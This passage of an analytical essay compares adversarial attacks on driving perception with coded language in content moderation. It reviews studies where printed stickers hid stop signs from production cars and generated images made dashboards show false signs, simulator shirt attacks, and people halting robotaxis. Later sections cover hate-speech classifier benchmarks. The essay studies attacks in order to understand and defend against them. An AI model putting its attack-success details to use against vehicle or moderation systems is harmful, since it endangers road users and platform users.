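To apply the definition of a pedestrian, one has to know whether something is a person, whether they are in the road and whether they are in or on a vehicle. Clothing affects none of these. If y(x) is the true label of a scene x, then adding any pattern p to someone's clothes leaves it unchanged:

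y(x with p) = y(x).

The method for computing an adversarial patch depends on the wearer still being a pedestrian, whatever the pattern. The program pastes thousands of versions of a pattern into photographs and doesn't have to check whether each photograph still shows a person. Hardt and colleagues assumed in their model that changing an input doesn't change its true class, which is a safe assumption for patterned clothing. Researchers who study text have to check each time whether a change has preserved the meaning, as Fillies and colleagues tried to do with language models.

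The detector's mistake is also easy to see. In the T-shirt videos, it draws a box around one person but not the other, although anyone watching can see both. A viewer doesn't have to know how the detector works, what the wearer intended or which forums the wearer reads. If two viewers disagreed, they could settle it by going to look in person.

The correct label for a post about "teaspoons" depends on the words and on what people mean by them at the time. Before the forum adopted the code, "The teaspoons are back again" was a remark about cutlery. A year later, the same sentence may express contempt for a minority. If the platform's rule covers such uses, the people who use the code have changed the correct label, though nobody can say exactly when. A classifier that hasn't changed then begins to give wrong answers.

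This affects how engineers can repair the two systems. To train a pedestrian detector against patterned clothes, they can paste patterns onto photographs they already have and keep every label, because the labels stay correct however many people wear such clothes. Moderators who learn about "teaspoons" have to rejudge posts once marked harmless, considering who wrote them and when. Fixed labels make errors easy to identify, but the nine defences show that these errors still aren't easy to prevent.

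Much of the disguise in content moderation works like an adversarial patch. A drug advertisement that says "w33d" is still a drug advertisement, just as a pedestrian wearing a patch is still a pedestrian. The contrast is therefore between patches and coined words rather than between pictures and text. A coined word gets its meaning from people agreeing to use it, and machine perception has no close equivalent because a pattern does not become a different kind of thing when enough people agree to wear it.

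### Costumes, boxes and cardboard cut-outs

Someone who crosses the road in a bear costume is still a pedestrian by the definition, since there is a person inside. A detector might report an animal, and so might a driver who sees the costume from a distance at dusk, so a quick look may not be enough to establish the true label. The VFACamou clothing raises the same difficulty because it is meant to deceive human observers as well as detectors. If it succeeded completely, a person labelling the photograph would see only trees and mark nobody. That label would be wrong, because the definition depends on who is in the road, not on what a photograph shows.

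A person sitting in the road inside a closed cardboard box is a more extreme case, because they can be found only by opening the box, not by studying the image. A detector that reports a cardboard box is wrong by the definition, but a careful human looking at the same image would make the same mistake. This would not count as an error if a pedestrian were defined as a person who is visible in the image, and the people who label image collections use something close to that definition. Thys and colleagues mention that in COCO, a standard collection, even a hand counts as a person. Under a rule based on visibility, someone in the box would be a pedestrian while their hand stuck out and would stop being one when they pulled it in, although a car would injure them just as badly. Only a definition that refers to the road, rather than the image, prevents people from changing their own label by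 covering themselves up.

The reverse happened in an experiment. To compare patches under identical conditions, the researchers who built patches from blocks of colour used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, because their pose and clothing stay the same. A cut-out isn't a person, so the detector was wrong when it labelled one as a person, and a patch that prevented this made the output correct. The researchers counted this as a successful attack. That is reasonable for comparing patches, but it works only because they had decided to treat the cardboard as a person.

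In each of these cases, knowing the facts is enough to settle the label. But if the person in the cardboard box puts it on wheels and a friend pushes it, people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether the person inside is a pedestrian or a vehicle occupant, because the definition doesn't say what counts as a vehicle. A child in a pram raises the same question without any disguise. Somebody has to decide where the boundary lies, as with reclaimed slurs. The decision about prams is likely to last much longer, though, because parents have no reason to redesign a pram to change how the child is classified.

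## What has happened on real roads

Researchers usually test patches on detectors that anyone can download, but the detector in a production car is a trade secret and only one part of the system that decides whether to brake. The first large test of patches on production cars used traffic signs instead of pedestrians, so nobody had to stand in front of a moving car.

### Four cars on a car park roof

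*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four cars by driving them past signs with printed stickers. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from four of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. Each car used a camera to recognise signs and showed the result to the driver. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five pairings of car and sign type.

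Every sticker was a hiding attack, computed to make the car miss the sign. The researchers rebuilt three methods from earlier papers, RP₂, SIB and FTE, because nobody had released the original code. They computed the stickers against two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks also working against the cars' own detectors. Five pairings, three methods and two detectors gave 30 combinations. The researchers tried each one three times, at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park. Without stickers, the cars recognised every sign.

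| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect. The two that worked hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs, but neither method could hide a speed limit sign from that car. The success rates reported in the original papers were a poor guide to these results. RP₂ worked despite having the lowest reported rate, while FTE, which had by far the highest, never did.

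The 6.67% figure is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that a given sticker will fool a given car. On the vulnerable model, the right sticker worked every time. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional successes with the other combinations, since a sticker that works one time in three would fail all three runs 30% of the time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted every car sold by five brands, including one they did not test, and assumed that all of a brand's models behave like the one they tested.

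### Signs that a car remembers

While investigating why so many stickers failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded on every run as if the sign were there. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

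The design is sensible for drivers because a stop sign applies until the car reaches it, even if a lorry blocks the view for part of the approach. A speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so the cars displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign.

Spatial memorisation makes it harder to hide a sign from a car and easier to make a false one appear. The car remembers a sign after a single detection, so an attacker hiding a sign has to prevent detection at every point on the approach, while an attacker faking one needs only one false detection.

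Suppose a car has n chances to detect a sign, the chances are independent, and an attack works at each of them with probability p. Then

hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ, and

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| p | n | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 20 | Practically never | 88% |

In the last row, the attack has only a one-in-ten chance of working at any moment, but it still makes the dashboard show a false sign on most drives.

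Real chances are not independent, and neither were the frames of the T-shirt videos. If all 20 chances always had the same result, both attacks in the first row would succeed 90% of the time. Real cars probably fall between this case and full independence. However the chances are linked, the probability of succeeding at all of them is at most p, and the probability of succeeding at least once is at least p. So when p is the same for both attacks, hiding is never easier than appearing.

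### Comparing the calculation with the paper's measures

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning but let an attack's success vary with distance. If a car can detect a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise what it sees, it gets d/(vt) chances. They divide the approach into k equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each stretch, f₁ to fₖ. Their two measures are

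SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)^(d/(kvt)) for hiding, and

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ)]^(d/(kvt)) for appearing.

If an attack works equally well at every distance, these reduce to the simpler formulas with n = d/(vt). At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.2 seconds, so 20 chances would mean that t, the time it needs to memorise the sign, is about 0.11 seconds. Only the manufacturers know the real value of t. The experiment shows that one second is enough, and the researchers average their results over values from 0.05 to 1 second. With p = 0.9, hiding would succeed 79% of the time if t were one second and less than 1% of the time if it were 0.05 seconds.

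Because the rates are multiplied, a low rate over one stretch of road can also make a hiding attack fail overall. FTE hid a stop sign from the research detector it was made for in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Its average was 47.5%, but a car with spatial memorisation would almost always have detected the sign by the time it got close.

| Method | Frames hidden, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Frames hidden, six other detectors | SysHA, six other detectors |
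|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Oddly, RP₂ and FTE have a higher SysHA on unfamiliar detectors than on their own. This is probably because the last column averages six models, and the average can rise considerably if a sticker fools just one or two of them at every distance.

SIB also has a version that makes a detector detect a stop sign that isn't there. Measured frame by frame on the detector it was designed against, the hiding version succeeds about three times as often as the appearing version. Over a vehicle's whole approach, the appearing version succeeds more often, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On detectors the attacks weren't designed against, the success rates are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

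Spatial memorisation doesn't fully explain why stickers failed on the car park roof. No sticker worked on the only car that didn't memorise signs, and the only car that stickers fooled did memorise them. Many of the stickers probably failed to transfer to an unknown detector, as patches on people often do.

The low speed also matters, because a car travelling at 5 mph has six times as many chances to detect a sign as one travelling at 30 mph. If a sticker has a 12% chance of hiding a sign through 20 detection attempts, it has a 70% chance of hiding it through the three or so attempts possible at 30 mph. The roof tests may therefore make cars that remember signs look safer than they would be on a street.

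A car can't rely on stored locations for pedestrians in the same way, because they move. But its sensors record a pedestrian many times as the car approaches, from changing distances and angles, and tracking can bridge short gaps between detections. A moderation system has far fewer useful chances to catch a disguised post. If the same classifier checks the same text 20 times, it will usually make the same mistake each time, so the 20 checks effectively count as one until someone updates the classifier or reads the post.

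### Pictures that cars read as signs

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the other half of the prediction, using pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. The researchers made the pictures with an image generator, printed them, and drove production cars from two brands past them ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the dashboard or central display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist.

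The contrast with 6.67% fits the calculation. But the cars, patterns and signs were different, so the contrast can't show how much of the gap is due to memorisation. The researchers counted a run as successful when the false sign appeared on the display, whether or not the car slowed down. They tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the vehicle stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs.

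Of the 121 people who judged the pictures, 21% thought they showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. In a second test, the researchers removed the lettering from generated stop signs. Only 19% of people still recognised them, but detectors did so 82% of the time. The detectors relied more on shape and colour than people did, which may explain why the two disagree.

### What people have done in traffic

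Searches of the web and of research papers found many experiments with computed patches, but no case of anyone using one against a car on a public road. The searches did not cover news archives or incident databases, which may hold such a case, and a driver whose car missed a sign might never suspect a sticker. The experiments also don't predict well what an attacker would achieve. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that researchers often test one particular vehicle on a purpose-built course, so it is unclear how well an attack would work on another driving system.

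People have interfered with driverless cars by simpler means. In 2024, an Arizona man named Jason Carr put on a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign and stood near the edge of a road. The motoring site CarExpert reports that Waymo robotaxis stopped for him and drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Viewers objected that the cars might have stopped because he seemed to be stepping into traffic, according to Carscoops, another motoring site. Carr tried again from the pavement, and the cars stopped in three of four attempts.

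That makes the shirt a more likely explanation, but four attempts are weak evidence without a comparison, such as the same man in the same place wearing a plain shirt. A car designed to drive cautiously might sometimes stop for him even then.

If the cars did respond to the picture, Carr had carried out an appearing attack without any computation. It is less obvious whether the cars were wrong to stop. A shirt isn't a traffic sign, but drivers are supposed to obey a road worker who holds one up. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix* quotes a company statement about another incident, in which the company says it prepares its cars to respond to a construction worker holding a stop sign. A driver stops at a fixed stop sign and then continues, but waits for a worker to lower a hand-held one. The cars waited until Carr's sign had gone. They may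 have treated him as a worker, in which case the definition of a valid sign needs more detail about who is displaying it.

In *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents, classes the episode as a hazard that caused no harm. A needless stop can still be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, usually through no fault of the Waymo. When the Waymos did make mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. One stopped in the right-hand lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Two other vehicles then collided, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

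One driver in the review appears to have rammed a Waymo on purpose, which required no deception. But crash records are poor evidence of how often people try to fool these cars, because a prank or protest that ends without a serious crash wouldn't be among the 78 cases.

### Two pedestrians and a flower

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, asked whether pedestrians could deliberately do with a less obvious picture what Carr had done with a stop sign. The study took place entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers removed the stop sign from a junction and placed pedestrians on the pavement nearby, wearing shirts with a picture of a red camellia altered so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign. The picture was meant to make the car stop for a sign that wasn't there, not to hide the pedestrians.

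A single shirt was too small to have this effect, so the researchers also split the picture between two pedestrians. In some runs the pedestrians stood still, and in others they walked at about the car's speed, which kept the picture in view longer. The researchers tested each arrangement ten times and counted a run as a success only if the car stopped completely while its software was reporting a stop sign.

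| Arrangement | Stops in ten runs |
|---|---|
| One pedestrian, standing or walking | 0 |
| Two standing pedestrians | 0 |
| Two walking, altered flower | 5 |
| Two walking, ordinary flower | 3 |
| Two walking, plain shirts | 1 |

Movement clearly made a difference, but the table gives little evidence that the computed pattern did. With so few runs, a gap of at least two stops in either direction would occur about 65% of the time if the altered and ordinary flowers worked equally well. Even the gap between the altered flower and plain shirts could easily be due to chance.

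The software's other outputs are consistent with this. With two people walking, it reported a stop sign 23.0 times per run for the ordinary flower and 22.3 for the altered one. On YOLOv5, the detector used to compute the pattern, the altered flower had worked in 32.57% of tests and the ordinary one in 0.66%. The alteration therefore had a large effect on the detector it was made for and perhaps none on the driving software. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that someone could print an ordinary red camellia on a shirt and stop a car by accident. Red flowers are common on clothes, so an engineer would have reason to fix this weakness even without attackers.

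The car's surroundings also helped. With no pedestrians in view, the software still reported a stop sign about six times per run as it approached the junction, and the researchers think the presence of people made it drive more cautiously. Only one of the 27 driving systems available to them stopped reliably at real stop signs, so they tested only that one.

The shirts also made the software report pedestrians less often, a side effect the wearers wouldn't want. It reported pedestrians 4.6 times per run when two people walked past in plain shirts, but only 1.6 times when they wore the altered flower. The researchers also discuss an earlier simulator study in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes was meant to make the car speed up and hit the wearer, an outcome a saboteur might want only for someone else.

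### Counting on the car to stop

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, in a campaign it called the Week of Cone (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). California regulators were about to vote on letting Waymo and Cruise expand in San Francisco, and the activists argued that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. They told people to choose empty cars. Cruise said the protest had little effect on its fleet.

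The cone was real, and it could stop the car even if the car classified it correctly, so a more accurate detector would not have got the car moving again. Someone had to remove the cone, or the company had to change how the car responded to a cone in that position.

People can also keep a driverless car from moving with their own bodies. One night in January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo with three people inside, punching the windows and shouting at them for "giving money to a robot". SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, says the attack lasted six minutes. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and did not take control of it remotely. The car drove away only when the man got distracted and moved far enough from it.

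According to Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers*, protesters have exploited the rule that stops the cars when a person is close. Harassers have exploited it too. SFist also reports that five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open its doors. 404 Media's *Men harassed a woman in a driverless Waymo* mentions people kicking the cars and standing on top of them.

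The man in San Francisco was in the road, not in the car, and the car apparently treated him as a pedestrian. His attack depended on this correct classification. An adversarial patch that hid him from the car would have spoiled his plan and might have killed him. Even people who hate driverless cars usually want to be recognised as pedestrians when they are standing in front of one. The activists and Carr also wanted the vehicle to stop and had no interest in hiding from it. These cases are exceptions to the idea that road users behave the same whatever the car does, but they do not support the idea that road users try to avoid being classified as pedestrians.

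A person with no grievance could exploit the same caution to save time. Suppose someone at the kerb would gain b by crossing now instead of waiting. If the car failed to stop, which happens with probability q, they would suffer a loss L. Stepping out is worthwhile when

b > qL.

Being hit by a car is so harmful that most people wait unless they are confident that the driver will stop. If a driverless car makes being hit ten times less likely, a benefit a tenth as large is enough to justify stepping out. The pedestrian hasn't disguised anything and the classifier hasn't made a mistake. Walking out in front of the car becomes more attractive as the car gets better at recognising people and yielding to them.

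The news reports describe anger, harassment and protest rather than impatience, so they don't show how often people do this. It also wouldn't always be safe. 404 Media cites NBC News interviews with 30 school crossing guards in San Francisco, a quarter of whom reported a close call with a Waymo. Understanding AI reports Waymo's estimate that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. That estimate reflects how people behave around the cars today. If pedestrians came to rely on the cars' caution and took more risks, the crash rate could rise with no change in the software, much as a moderation classifier's error rate can rise when writers learn what it misses.

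A company can reduce the opportunity by making its cars more assertive. According to SFist, Waymo's cars have become somewhat more aggressive and human-like but remain very cautious near crosswalks. *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a Waymo making a U-turn beside a sign that prohibited it, in front of two San Bruno police officers who were discussing this change. A more assertive car might have got the passengers in San Francisco away sooner, but SFist points out that it might have struck the attacker or a bystander. The software would also have to distinguish an attacker from someone who has fallen in front of the car or is trying to warn its passengers. All of them are pedestrians, so the car can't use the class definition alone to determine which of them it may drive around.

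## Defining harm by wording or by what a message does

The definition of a pedestrian depends on where people are, not on what they are doing. The simplest definition of hate speech would be a list of words, and any post containing a listed word would count, however the writer used it. A platform can instead define hate speech by the act, for example as degrading people for a protected characteristic in any wording, so that the words matter only as evidence of the act.

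When a platform defines harm by a list of words, writers can check a post before they publish it, reviewers rarely disagree about whether a word is on the list, and a program can apply the list to millions of posts at almost no cost. But this definition misses harmful posts that use unlisted words, and it includes harmless uses of listed ones. According to The Forward, Meta has said the Arabic word "shaheed", or "martyr", probably leads to more removals on its platforms than any other word or phrase. The Oversight Board called this moderation overbroad, because people use the word to praise terrorists but also to honour victims of natural disasters.

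A definition by function covers a new word as soon as someone uses it to degrade people, and it doesn't cover a harmless word that someone misspells to get past a filter. But somebody has to judge what each message does, and the text alone may not be enough. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message may be a step in grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. To tell the two apart, a platform has to know who sent the message and what they wrote before, which means analysing more of people's private conversations.

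### One coinage and one reclaimed slur

HateCheck, a public collection of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, includes pairs in which the same word appears in an attack and in a harmless remark. The last two rows of the table show one of these pairs. The first two rows use the forum's code word for a minority.

| Post | Definition by wording | Definition by function |
|---|---|---|
| "The teaspoons are ruining this town" | In the class only after someone lists "teaspoons" | In the class |
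| "We're short of teaspoons" | In the class once the word is on the list | Not in the class |
| "That's only natural for a queer like you" | In the class if "queer" is on the list | In the class |
| "We fought hard for queer rights" | In the class if "queer" is on the list | Not in the class |

Under a definition by wording that lists "queer", a classifier that removes the sentence about queer rights is correct, and only a change to the definition would keep the sentence up. Under a definition by function, the same removal is an error. Likewise, the attack on "teaspoons" is a boundary shift under the word list and an ordinary miss under the definition by function. Switching to a definition by function therefore moves the work from the people who maintain the list to the classifier and the reviewers, without making these posts easier to classify.

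Classifiers often misclassify harmless uses of slurs. Sabadin and colleagues cite the 2021 HateCheck tests, in which four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless sentences with swear words. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

### Five systems in eleven languages

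To see whether newer systems do better, Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck and its multilingual successor, whose sentences native speakers wrote or checked. For each language they took about 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as ones that quote abuse to object to it, and about 140 hateful sentences with no slur, swear word or open insult. A system that reacts to alarming words should do badly on this test, because most of those words are in the harmless sentences.

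They tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three language models built to screen requests to chatbots: PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. In most languages, they ran the slower language models on only a sample of the harmless sentences.

The scores in the table show how often a system would rank a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The word list produces no scores to rank, so its column shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences it caught and the share of harmless ones it passed. The last column shows balanced accuracy for individual native speakers.

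| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

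Across all eleven languages, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language fell reliably short of native speakers, by between 6 and 55 percentage points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and three language models in French. The French native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, so the standard in French was low. The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck includes only sentences on which most annotators agreed, but 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages also fell short.

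Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still decide largely by wording. That is clearly true of the word list, which flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences but only 39.3% of the hateful ones. The conclusion is less convincing for PolyGuard, which ranked English sentences correctly 87% of the time even though the offensive words were in the harmless group. It seems to recognise much of what a sentence does, though less reliably than people. At its usual threshold it also flagged 60.7% of the harmless English sentences, which suggests that the threshold is part of its problem.

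The larger models did much better than the small one in nine languages, averaging 0.81 against 0.65. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, they scored hardly any better. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, yet missed 15.9% of the hateful ones. On a platform that used it this way, Arabic speakers would lose more harmless posts than anyone else and see more abuse than speakers of most other languages.

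The larger Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the hateful sentences in English and 77.1% in Hindi. That gap is 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 expected by chance if the system worked equally well in every language. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, because its Hindi entries are in a different script and couldn't match the text. If the researchers had reported only false alarms, the list would have looked fairest in Hindi.

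None of this shows that a system that defines harm by what a message does would do better. Sabadin and colleagues didn't test one. They hypothesise that such a system would separate harmful from harmless messages well, and that it would serve languages more evenly, because people threaten and deceive each other in every language, though in different words. They concede that a system must still understand a language to recognise a threat in it. Nobody has yet built the test sets needed to check these hypotheses for grooming or scams.

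Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which develops systems of this kind, and Kingston advises it, so the researchers also have a commercial interest in the answer. They disclose this and tested none of the company's products. Their choice of systems may have made existing moderation look worse than it is, since three of the five were designed to classify requests to chatbots, not social media posts. On the other hand, HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on some of its sentences, which could have improved their results.

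### Giving a model the definition

A language model might be able to tell reclaimed uses of a slur from derogatory ones if its instructions explained the difference. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this on the 300 posts from the earlier study in which members of the targeted groups disagreed about reporting. A third of the posts contain a racial slur, a third a homophobic one and a third a sexist one. At least five members of the targeted group judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory, and Chance and Chang used the majority view.

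They tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). For comparison, they also tested Perspective, an older toxicity detector. Agreement with the majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. For the racial slur, nearly every system scored below zero. The moderation systems were no better as a group than the general-purpose models.

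About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when their instructions included definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

LlamaGuard 3 already defined hate by what a message does. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics, which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't do. The model still flagged reclaimed uses of the racial and homophobic slurs at high rates. Those flags were errors by its own definition, so a good definition wasn't enough to prevent them.

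Adding explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma by 0.11 to 0.27, but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not take such instructions. ShieldGemma's score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the score of about 0.74 that a program would get by calling every post reclaimed.

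ShieldGemma improved mostly because it became more lenient. The researchers had added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the racial slur, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. A platform that added the sentence would wrongly remove fewer posts but also let more abuse through.

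The models may have done badly partly because the basic instructions left out an assumption that the annotators had to make, which was that the writer belonged to the targeted group. The longer instructions included it, so some of the improvement may come from the assumption rather than the definitions. The majority label also doesn't show where annotators disagreed. The language models were fairly old, and several were small, so current ones may do better.

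Even a better model couldn't reliably work out from a short post who wrote it. A platform could ask users for their ethnicity or sexual orientation, but many would reasonably refuse to give a company that information just to be allowed to use a word. Chance and Chang suggest that platforms automate decisions only for categories that don't depend on the speaker's identity and send the rest to human reviewers.

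### Rules that readers apply in the same way

These difficulties are a good argument for rules that leave less to judgement. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that takes a policy and a post and outputs whether the post violates the policy. Every policy in its training data has the same four parts, which the table fills in for the forum.

| Part of the policy | Example |
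|---|---|
| Definition | Contempt for people because they belong to the minority |
| What violates the policy | Calling members of the minority objects, animals or dirt, including any post in which "teaspoons" do things that only people do |
| Exceptions | A post that quotes such a remark and explicitly rejects it |
| Borderline example | "Two teaspoons moved in next door" violates the policy, because cutlery doesn't move house |

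The researchers exclude criteria that require outside information, such as whether a claim is true or what the writer intended. They contrast a vague ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the groups. The second ban describes an act, which shows that a rule can be predictable without being a list of words.

The researchers trained the model on identical posts with opposite labels under different policies, so that it would have to read the policy. A model that relied on a general sense of what is offensive would get many of these wrong. This training works only if each policy has one clear answer for nearly every post. The researchers therefore had another language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, and an automated tool labelled the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, they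 looked for the ambiguity and rewrote the policy, until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

They describe 0.9 as a standard for agreement among people, but the procedure compares one tool's readings of two texts. Two people might still disagree about a rule that the tool reads consistently. The test is still useful because a rule whose result changes when reworded is probably unclear to people too.

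CoPE reached an F1 score of 91% for hate speech on policies and posts that weren't in its training data, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. Both scored 84% on Ethos, a hate speech dataset from outside the project. CoPE scored only 73% for harassment, and the researchers don't know whether the data or the subject caused the lower score. They tested CoPE only in English, and the two lead researchers work at Zentropi, the company that makes it.

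For a platform whose users keep inventing words, the main benefit of a written policy is that moderators can update it quickly. When the forum moves from "teaspoons" to "Tuesdays", someone can add a line to the policy that afternoon instead of collecting examples and retraining a classifier. But somebody still has to notice the new word, and anyone who reads the policy can see how to avoid it. For example, "The teaspoons are back again" expresses the same contempt but doesn't clearly meet the criterion, because it could also be about cutlery.

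The format suits reclaimed slurs less well, because Meta's exception for them depends on the speaker's intention and CoPE's policies can't refer to intentions. A more explicit rule might allow a slur when the writer claims to belong to the group it targets. That would protect some people who use reclaimed slurs, but not those who don't say they belong to the group, and an abuser could satisfy the rule by lying.

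### The word "Zionist" on Meta's platforms

Meta's hate speech rules protect people from attacks on their religion or nationality, but not from attacks on their politics. A Zionist is a supporter of Zionism, the political movement behind the founding of Israel, but some people write "Zionists" when they mean Jews or Israelis. Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) explains that the company treats a word as a direct reference to a protected group if people commonly understand it that way.

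Before July 2024, Meta treated "Zionist" as such a proxy only in comparisons of Zionists to rats, a known antisemitic image, and in posts whose context made the meaning clear, such as one that mentioned that Jews were celebrating Passover and then expressed hatred of "those Zionists". Yet a Facebook moderator told The Intercept (2021) anonymously that in practice the rule "leaves very little wiggle room for criticism of Zionism".

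When Meta considered extending the rule, it met more than ten Arab, Muslim and pro-Palestinian organisations. Bhuiyan and Paul (2024), in *Meta allegedly reviews hate speech policy on 'Zionist' term*, reported concern that a wider rule would lead to more censorship of pro-Palestinian posts. Meta consulted 145 people and organisations in all and announced the new rule on 9 July 2024. The examples in the table are invented except for the last, which is Meta's.

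| Post | Before July 2024 | From July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Zionists are rats" | Removed | Removed |
| "Zionists control the media" | Depended on context | Removed |
| "Zionists should not exist" | Depended on context | Removed |
| "Supporters of the Zionist movement are fools" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Zionists are war criminals" | Depended on context | Left open |

The new rule defines harm by both a post's wording and what the post does. It applies only to posts that use one particular word and also do one of several listed things, such as calling for physical harm or mocking people for having a disease. It exempts posts explicitly about the political movement.

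The World Jewish Congress welcomed the change as "much-needed" (Israel Hayom, 2024). Many of the people Meta consulted regarded "Zionists" as a proxy for Jews or Israelis, especially when used alongside old conspiracy theories about Jewish power. Many others told the company that the word refers to followers of an ideology, and that people now mostly use it for the Israeli government and its supporters. Meta acknowledged that there was "nothing approaching a global consensus" on what people mean by it.

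Meta left open how to treat "Zionists are war criminals" and asked the Oversight Board for guidance. It submitted three posts about nationalities, none of which contained the word "Zionist". According to Meta's *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), one post called all Israelis criminals, another called Americans and Russians criminals, and the third called all Indians rapists. In September 2024 the Board agreed with the removal of the posts about Israelis and Indians but told Meta to restore the one about Americans and Russians.

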